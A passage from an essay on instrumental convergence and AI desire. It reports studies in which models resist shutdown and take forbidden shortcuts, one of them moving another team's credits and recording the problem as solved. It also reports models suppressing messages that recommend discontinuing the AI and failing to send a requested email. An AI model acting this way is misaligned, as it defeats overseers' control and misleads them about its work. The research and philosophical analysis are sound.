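| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
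|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, but under observation | 6 |
| Baseline, but with a vague policy | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Raising the stakes made almost no difference. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, though most of those runs still ended without a shortcut. In one blocked run of the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits and recorded the problem as solved. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for none.

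The total of 86 somewhat overstates how often models broke rules. In 18 cases the policy permitted the shortcut, and an audit of the transcripts found three others in which the model doesn't seem to have taken one. In a follow-up on three of the tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder to report obstacles instead.

The most informative comparison is between 17 and 1, because the shortcut was permitted in both versions and only its usefulness changed. A model that wanted to finish the task would behave this way, but so would one that had only learned to use whatever tool removes an obstacle. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the benchmark records what models do, not their latent goals, and that it doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

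A much larger study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), found less sensitivity to results. The researchers varied twelve features of eleven simulated workplaces independently and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. They measured how each feature changed the odds of "unsanctioned" behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Six features were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing goals, including a conflict between the model's stated goal and the humans' goals, and whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything. The other six included the date and instructions to consult humans when unsure.

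The two groups explained about equal shares of the variation. This split is hard to interpret because, as UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges, choosing different features might have changed it. The experimenter's choices matter here, as they did with the two suffixes. The effects of single features are easier to interpret. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans', raised the odds of the behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Whether the act would work had only a small effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the behaviour.

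This seems at odds with the drop from 17 to 1, but the scenarios conveyed usefulness in different ways. Järviniemi and colleagues say they tended to signal usefulness subtly, but often spelled out goal conflicts over several paragraphs. They also don't know whether the models formed the intended beliefs about usefulness. In *Instrumental Choices*, a model could find out what was useful by using the tools.

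Järviniemi and colleagues describe their method as behaviourist, which leaves open why a model acts as it does. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase. Recent Claude models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but often failed to send the email when there was one. This failure counts as unsanctioned, but the transcripts show that the models often asked the user for clarification first, which may be what a careful assistant should do. The rate of unsanctioned behaviour can't be used to tell caution from obstruction, because that requires knowing something about how the model arrives at its response.

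### Resisting shutdown with and without a wish to survive

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, reported that some language models interfered with their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises the fuller version of the experiment. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, and partway through they received notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

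*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, proposes that the model resists shutdown because its instructions conflict, rather than because it wishes to survive. The user has asked it to solve maths problems and also to comply with shutdown, and it can't do both. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this explanation by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

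| Condition | Immediate compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7 |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84 |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before the task | 100 |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100 |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100 |

The 7 per cent cannot be compared with Palisade's figures, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even trying to hand in the answers early. The last row is the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model that wanted to survive would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the last problem as before it, while a model that was only trying to finish the problems would no longer have a reason to resist.

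The warning about replacement is a weaker test than it looks, because Google DeepMind tried it only together with the clearest instructions, which could easily override a mild preference for survival. Adding the warning to the second condition would have been more revealing, since compliance there was 84 per cent and could have fallen noticeably. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, but Google DeepMind didn't report trying them on Grok 4, the model that had resisted most. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible, and argues only that this experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

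Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether shutdown matters by telling a model to recommend one dessert, also telling it that another is better, and seeing whether it wavers. In their view, this would be formally equivalent to many of the reported conflicts, but nobody would find it alarming. The proposal resembles the relabelling test that the maximiser and the satisficer passed in the Pac-Man example. If a model wavers equally often when we replace shutdown with a dessert, its behaviour depends on the conflict between instructions and not on what they are about. If it wavers more over shutdown, the conflict alone does not explain the difference.

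The two groups partly agreed. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task, and say they never claimed it came from a general will to survive. A sharper disagreement arose in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. One commenter thought the model had seen that staying on would help with its task, and had acted on this except where explicit instructions outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that this was only a narrow, task-dependent kind of instrumental convergence. The researcher said a general kind, in which reinforcement learning had made the model preserve itself whenever it could, was possible but unnecessary to explain the results. The commenter answered that the worry had always been about the narrow kind, which is a fair reading of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot.

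The explanation by ambiguity doesn't attribute a wish to survive to the model, but it still uses mental language. Google DeepMind describes the model as attempting to complete what it "perceives as the primary goal" and as unsure how to prioritise. The five percentages can be reported without these phrases. But before the researchers tested what the model did once its task was done, the idea that it was trying to finish the task gave them a reason to expect full compliance, which the first four percentages alone would not have done.

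## Is a permutable parameter a desire under another name?

Turner took the word "retargetability" from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, where it describes physical systems that Flint calls *optimising systems*. These systems can start from any of a large set of arrangements and tend towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, even if something disturbs them on the way.

One of Flint's examples of an optimising system is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If we overwrite the guess while the program is running, it corrects the error and still arrives at 1.414. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one will probably change where they come to rest.

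In Flint's sense, an optimising system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing the 2 in the program to a 3 would do this, and so would changing a few memory cells in a robot that carries a vase to a particular spot. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system, but no tiny change will make it roll somewhere else. A tree is an intermediate case, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genetic code in all its cells.

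The word "retargetable" originally applied only to systems that already home in on something. Flint suggests that the ability to change a system's target without losing robustness may point to a concept similar to agency. But the essay doesn't require an optimising system to have intentions. Flint finds it tempting to ask whether a tree can "really" optimise without them, but sets the question aside.

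Turner dropped two of Flint's conditions. He remarked that the physical size of the change didn't matter for his purposes, as long as only a single parameter changed. Under Turner and Tadepalli's formal definition, a procedure need not be an optimising system before or after the change, so a billiard table can qualify. If five of six possible opening shots leave the black ball on the left half of the table and one leaves it on the right, the table is 5-fold retargetable from right to left, although the balls have no target in Flint's sense.

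### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

If retargetability alone doesn't imply a goal, we might look for a separate measure of goal-directedness and ask how the two relate. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick a policy at random. The second is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first.

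We can work this out for the two-button machine, on which pressing A first is fatal. Suppose that each of the three final screens has a random reward and that an agent indifferent between two plans picks one at random.

| Plan | Final screen | Chance if picked at random | Chance if picked to suit random rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | dark | 1/4 | 1/6 | .67 |
| A, then B | dark | 1/4 | 1/6 | .67 |
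| B, then A | red | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| B, then B | green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.33 |

Larger environments have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a given policy. If a perfect classifier gives a 40 per cent probability that a policy was picked to suit random rewards, the policy's score is .4/.6, or about .67.

In an appendix, they connect the score to Turner and Tadepalli's work by suggesting that a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable over many permutations of a reward function. This seems to confuse a property of a policy with retargetability, which is a property of the procedure that turns reward functions into policies. If one policy is optimal for many reward functions, we can often swap one of those functions for another without having to change the policy, whereas retargetability requires the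 swap to change what happens.

The score also depends on where a policy leads, not on how the agent came to have it. An agent carefully designed to seek death would score .67 in the table, while an agent that pressed B and then A by chance would score 1.33. If the random rewards were assigned to whole histories of presses and screens, all four plans would score 1.

Xu and Rivera tried the method on 10,000 small environments with ten states each. The classifier's most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in one state, which counted against goal-directedness, and the next was how many states the policy could move to directly from the states it visited. They take this as evidence connecting the score to power-seeking. But the theorem about optimal policies already leads us to expect that policies chosen to suit random rewards will keep more options open, so the result is weak evidence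 that the score measures goal-directedness.

They also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on maths problems, giving some versions feedback on every word or word fragment and others on only one per sequence. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds from their internal activity, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. So sparse feedback seems to leave a recognisable trace in a network, but calling that trace goal-directedness requires a further assumption.

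Other measures are closer to the ordinary idea of a goal. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2023 that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different consequences. Brown and Young's object scores test how consistently a particular agent ranks outcomes. Neither measure requires that anyone could change what the agent pursues.

### Three systems and several theories of desire

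Measures of this kind don't settle what a desire is, and philosophers have given several answers. We can test these answers on the numerical rule from the die example, the Pac-Man maximiser, and a thermostat with a dial. Suppose the numerical rule runs on a machine with two recordings of joystick moves, one leading to the ghost and the other to a fruit. The maximiser has a map of the maze and searches it for a route to the ending with the highest number.

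According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire, in its simplest form, is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. All three systems have desires under this theory. But it attributes too many desires even to people, because someone who stutters is disposed to stutter without wanting to.

More careful versions include beliefs. For Michael Smith, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Under a similar definition from Robert Stalnaker, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote in *AI Wellbeing*, people who desire something are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true.

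We can test these versions with a false belief. Suppose the cherry has the 10, and we swap the ghost and the cherry on the maximiser's map. The maximiser goes left and dies. If the map had been right, going left would have led to the cherry, so the maximiser passes, provided we count a map as a set of beliefs. The machine with two recordings fails because it has nothing that could be mistaken.

The thermostat is a borderline case. If we hold a candle under its sensor in a cold room, it switches the heating off, which would be the right response if the reading were correct. But the thermostat has nothing like a belief about what its switch does. If an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner by mistake, the thermostat will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. It therefore falls short of Smith's definition, and it also fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

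Some critics think that a disposition guided by beliefs isn't necessarily a desire. *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie in which a demon plants a chip in the brain of a man called Radioman. Whenever Radioman believes that he can turn on a radio within reach, he turns it on. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. If the demon could also set the chip to make him turn on televisions instead, Radioman would be retargetable, but he wouldn't seem any closer to wanting something.

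A want can also be more specific than the words for it. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) describes Millie, who wants to drink milk but isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk in her refrigerator. A maximiser that gave "milk" a 10 and everything else a 0 would drink the spoiled milk. To match Millie, it would need separate numbers for fresh and spoiled milk. Dividing outcomes more finely in this way can change the count, as Dreamland did.

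Daniel Dennett approached the question through the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its beliefs and desires make sensible. *True Believers* contrasts the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact, with the view that it is more like having style or talent, and gives some weight to both. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics. If they never took the intentional stance, they would still miss perfectly objective patterns in human behaviour.

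Dennett was willing to take the stance even towards a thermostat, saying that it closes its switch because it "wants" the room to be warmer. Jonathan Bennett's reply, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a *unity condition*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so describing them as attempts to get food tells us something new. But a single mechanical explanation covers everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants a warmer room adds little, and the same is true of the machine with two recordings.

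The maximiser does better if the mazes vary. Its moves in one maze may have nothing in common with its moves in another, except that both lead to the cherry. Retargeting also makes the stance more useful here. If we move the 10 from the cherry to the apple, we can predict where the maximiser will end up in any maze by changing one word of our description. But if we change the recording machine's number from 1 to 4, we have to look up which recording it plays.

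A third group of theories requires something inside the system that stands for what it wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Jerry Fodor's conditions for beliefs and desires. Such states must have content that we can evaluate, they must cause things, and the generalisations of commonsense psychology must be largely true of them. The number 4 on the die causes Pac-Man to survive, but it doesn't stand for surviving. The thermostat's dial position arguably stands for a temperature, but very little commonsense psychology applies to it. The maximiser's numbers come closer to meeting these conditions if it stores and consults them, which Theorem A.13 doesn't require.

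Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some existing programs, called language agents, meet Fodor's conditions. Language agents use a language model to make plans and store their memories in text files. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. If the sentence in the file is a desire, then swapping the goals in two agents' files permutes their desires. Whether language agents have desires is controversial, but the parameter in this case has at least the content and effects that representational theories require.

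Timothy Schroeder's theory, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would attribute desires to a different part of the Montezuma's Revenge example. On this theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A training process that detects whether the player has a sword and adjusts the network accordingly comes fairly close to this. The trained player no longer learns, so it would have no desires. Someone who held this theory could call the reward function a desire, but that desire would belong to the training process, while the player would do any power-seeking.

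Finally, some philosophers identify desire with a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. We have no reason to think that any of the three test systems feels either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that desire requires pleasure, since it seems conceivable that someone could act on a desire to do their duty without taking pleasure in it.

### Changing the target and blocking the route

The theories based on action and prediction concern what a system does when its circumstances change. For example, someone who wants something will tend to try another way of getting it if the usual way is blocked. Retargetability concerns what happens when we change the parameter setting. A system can have either property without the other.

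| System | Does a new setting lead to a new outcome? | Does the same outcome follow if we block the usual route? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with two recordings | yes | no |
| Maximiser with a map | yes | yes, if there is another route |
| Thermostat with a dial | yes | despite an open window, but not crossed wires |
| Ball in a valley | not without reshaping the valley | after a nudge, but not past a barrier |
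| Person with an unchangeable want | no | yes |

The first row shows that something can be retargetable without wanting anything. For the last row, suppose Nora wants tea, and no argument, drug or difference in her upbringing could have made her want something else. If her kettle is broken, she goes to a café, and if the café is closed, she asks a neighbour. She clearly wants tea, and none of the theories above requires that a desire could have been different. But if we take her upbringing as the parameter, every setting leads to tea, as every number leads to the ghost under the stubborn rule, so Nora is not retargetable from tea to anything else.

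Galen Strawson, defending the pleasure theory, gives a more extreme case. He imagines beings that can feel pleasure and displeasure but were never able to act. If they have desires, as he thinks, changing those desires would not change what they do.

Nora's case also shows that retargetability isn't necessary for seeking power. A chess robot whose goal nobody could have changed might still resist being switched off. Theorem 3.6 gives no reason to expect this, since there are no other settings to compare. Omohundro's older argument does, because it starts from the goal the robot has.

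### Has the desire gone, or only moved?

For Theorem 3.6, the case that the 2022 result removes desire is straightforward. The proof needs only a parameter and some permutations, and the machine with two recordings meets its conditions. Only one of the theories above attributes a desire to that machine, and that theory also implies that people who stutter want to stutter.

A defender of this view can also argue that even an outcome-indexed parameter needn't involve a want. Suppose we keep shaking a tray with a ball in it. The tray has one hollow on the left and two on the right, all of the same width and shape but of different depths. In an idealised physical model, the ball's chances of being in each hollow follow the Boltzmann chooser's rule, which takes its name from this physics, with depth in place of utility and harder shaking in place of a higher temperature. If the depths are 10,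 5 and 0 and we shake gently, four of the six ways of arranging them favour the right-hand side, just as four settings favoured fruit.

The depths of the hollows give each outcome a number, and where the ball settles depends on those numbers, so Theorem A.13 applies. The depths play the role of a goal in the thin sense that the outcome varies with which hollow we make deepest, but hardly anyone would say that the ball wants to be in that hollow.

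One philosophical view treats an easily changed goal parameter as evidence that a system lacks desires. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that builds on Dennett's later work, argues that real caring has to be made up of simpler caring in a system's parts. A corporation that replaces an employee still aims at profit, but a volunteer club's aims shift when its members change, because those aims are made up of what the members want. On this view, the goals of a thermostat or of AlphaGo are "thin". Nobody could give the club a new aim by changing one parameter, and a system whose aims anyone could replace that easily probably doesn't care about them.

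The abstract adds that an AI system indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool, and easier to shut down safely. This may be true if its operators can always change its parameter. But indifference alone doesn't help them, because a capable system that brings about whatever outcome its parameter specifies may work around an operator who is in the way, as it would any other obstacle.

The opposing case starts from the standard account of action in terms of belief and desire. As Pettit (1998) points out in *Desire*, that account defines desire by the role it plays together with belief, not by any particular feeling. If that is all a desire is, leaving feelings out of the description doesn't remove the desire. Neither does giving the parameter a dull name, as McDermott might have advised, because its role stays the same.

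A thermostat has a crude version of this division of labour. Its thermometer is supposed to match the room's temperature, and the room's temperature is supposed to match the setting on its dial. Philosophers call these two *directions of fit*, and as PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* explains, they often define beliefs by the first and desires by the second. The maximiser's map has the first direction of fit and its list of utilities has the second, while the number on the die has neither.

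The reversed die and the two-button machine showed that the theorem's link with survival depends on a parameter that assigns numbers to outcomes and a procedure that follows those numbers. So extending Theorem 3.6 to claims about keeping options open seems to bring back the goal role.

The ball in the tray shows that this is still not enough for a desire, or for the kind of power-seeking that worries people. If we put a barrier across the middle of the tray, a ball on the left stays there. Flint similarly compares a ball in a valley, which stops at a barrier, with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. We can expect a sufficiently intelligent robot to lift the ball over the barrier. An operator reaching for an off switch is more like a barrier than like a change of depth. The ball in the tray tends to end up on the right, as the theorem describes, but it doesn't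 resist anybody.

We can predict resistance only if a system keeps pursuing the outcome it is set to when it meets obstacles, including unfamiliar ones. Such a system has both properties in the table, and on action-based theories of desire it would probably count as having a desire. Someone who thinks desire requires feeling or caring could deny this and still make the same prediction. A middle position draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action, which distinguishes intentional action from simpler goal-directed activity, such as that of Harry Frankfurt's spider. To predict that a machine will resist shutdown, we need to assume that it is goal-directed at about the spider's level.

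### Can we make anything retargetable by describing it differently?

All these verdicts depend on what we count as the system and what as its setting. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can't avoid such choices. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

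We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that goal, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out such descriptions, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for descriptions that help us predict behaviour.

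Retargetability avoids the problem of the zero reward function, because permuting a list of zeros changes nothing. But it has the same problem with boundaries. If we draw the boundary around a thermostat, the dial is an input, and anyone can retarget the thermostat by turning it. If we draw it around the thermostat and the person who lives with it, turning the dial is something the system does to keep that person comfortable, so the dial is no longer a setting that we can vary from outside.

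We can also get almost any result we want by choosing the parameter. The stubborn rule sends Pac-Man to the ghost whatever number we give it, but we could swap the console's cartridge and count that choice as the setting. With one stubborn cartridge and five that lead to fruit, the console is 5-fold retargetable from death to survival. In general, if a system can produce B under some conditions, we can list enough of them to make it count as retargetable to B. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan warns of a similar problem with dispositions. If we are too generous about the conditions that can trigger a disposition, it becomes trivial that everyone who has a desire is disposed to act on it, since they would bring about what they desire if they could.

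It doesn't follow that retargetability depends only on the observer. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. Even if they are right, there are still facts about a system once we have fixed the frame. For example, if we choose to treat the cartridge as a setting, what each cartridge does doesn't depend on our choice.

An outcome-indexed parameter is also harder to invent than a bare label. Suppose we read the reversed die's numbers as utilities. Each of the five fatal numbers becomes "ghost 1, everything else 0", and the safe number becomes "cherry 1, everything else 0", if the cherry is the fruit that Pac-Man gets. These utilities describe his behaviour correctly, but the five fatal numbers are now a single setting, so the 5-to-1 tendency to die becomes a tie. The orbit also has a third member, "apple 1, everything else 0", and no number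 on the die sends Pac-Man to the apple.

We could add a seventh number that plays a recording of the route to the apple. With enough recordings, we could make any machine that plays them appear to follow our utilities. But we would have to find every route ourselves and put it into the setting. Flint's requirement of a microscopic change was useful here because it excludes settings that already contain most of the solution.

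In the Montezuma's Revenge example, the player has five possible actions at each of 1,000 steps, so specifying every action takes about 2,300 bits. If the player can reach 5,300 different final screens, specifying one of them takes about 12 bits. A machine that only replays button presses needs the longer setting, while a player that can find its own way to a screen needs only the shorter one. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of agency, which Xu and Rivera summarise, uses a similar comparison. Roughly, a system scores highly if there is a goal with a short description, and any program that achieves that goal as well as the system does must be much longer than the description.

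The length of a description depends on the language, so this measure still needs a frame. But no language can give most of the long settings short descriptions, because only 8,191 strings have fewer than 13 bits. We could write a codebook with one working route for each of the 5,300 screens, and a 13-bit code could then select any of them. If we count the codebook as part of the machine, we can easily retarget it by naming an outcome, though it still can't cope with a blocked door. If we leave the codebook outside, the machine only replays what we give it. The correct description depends on where we draw the machine's boundary, but in both cases somebody had to find the 5,300 routes.
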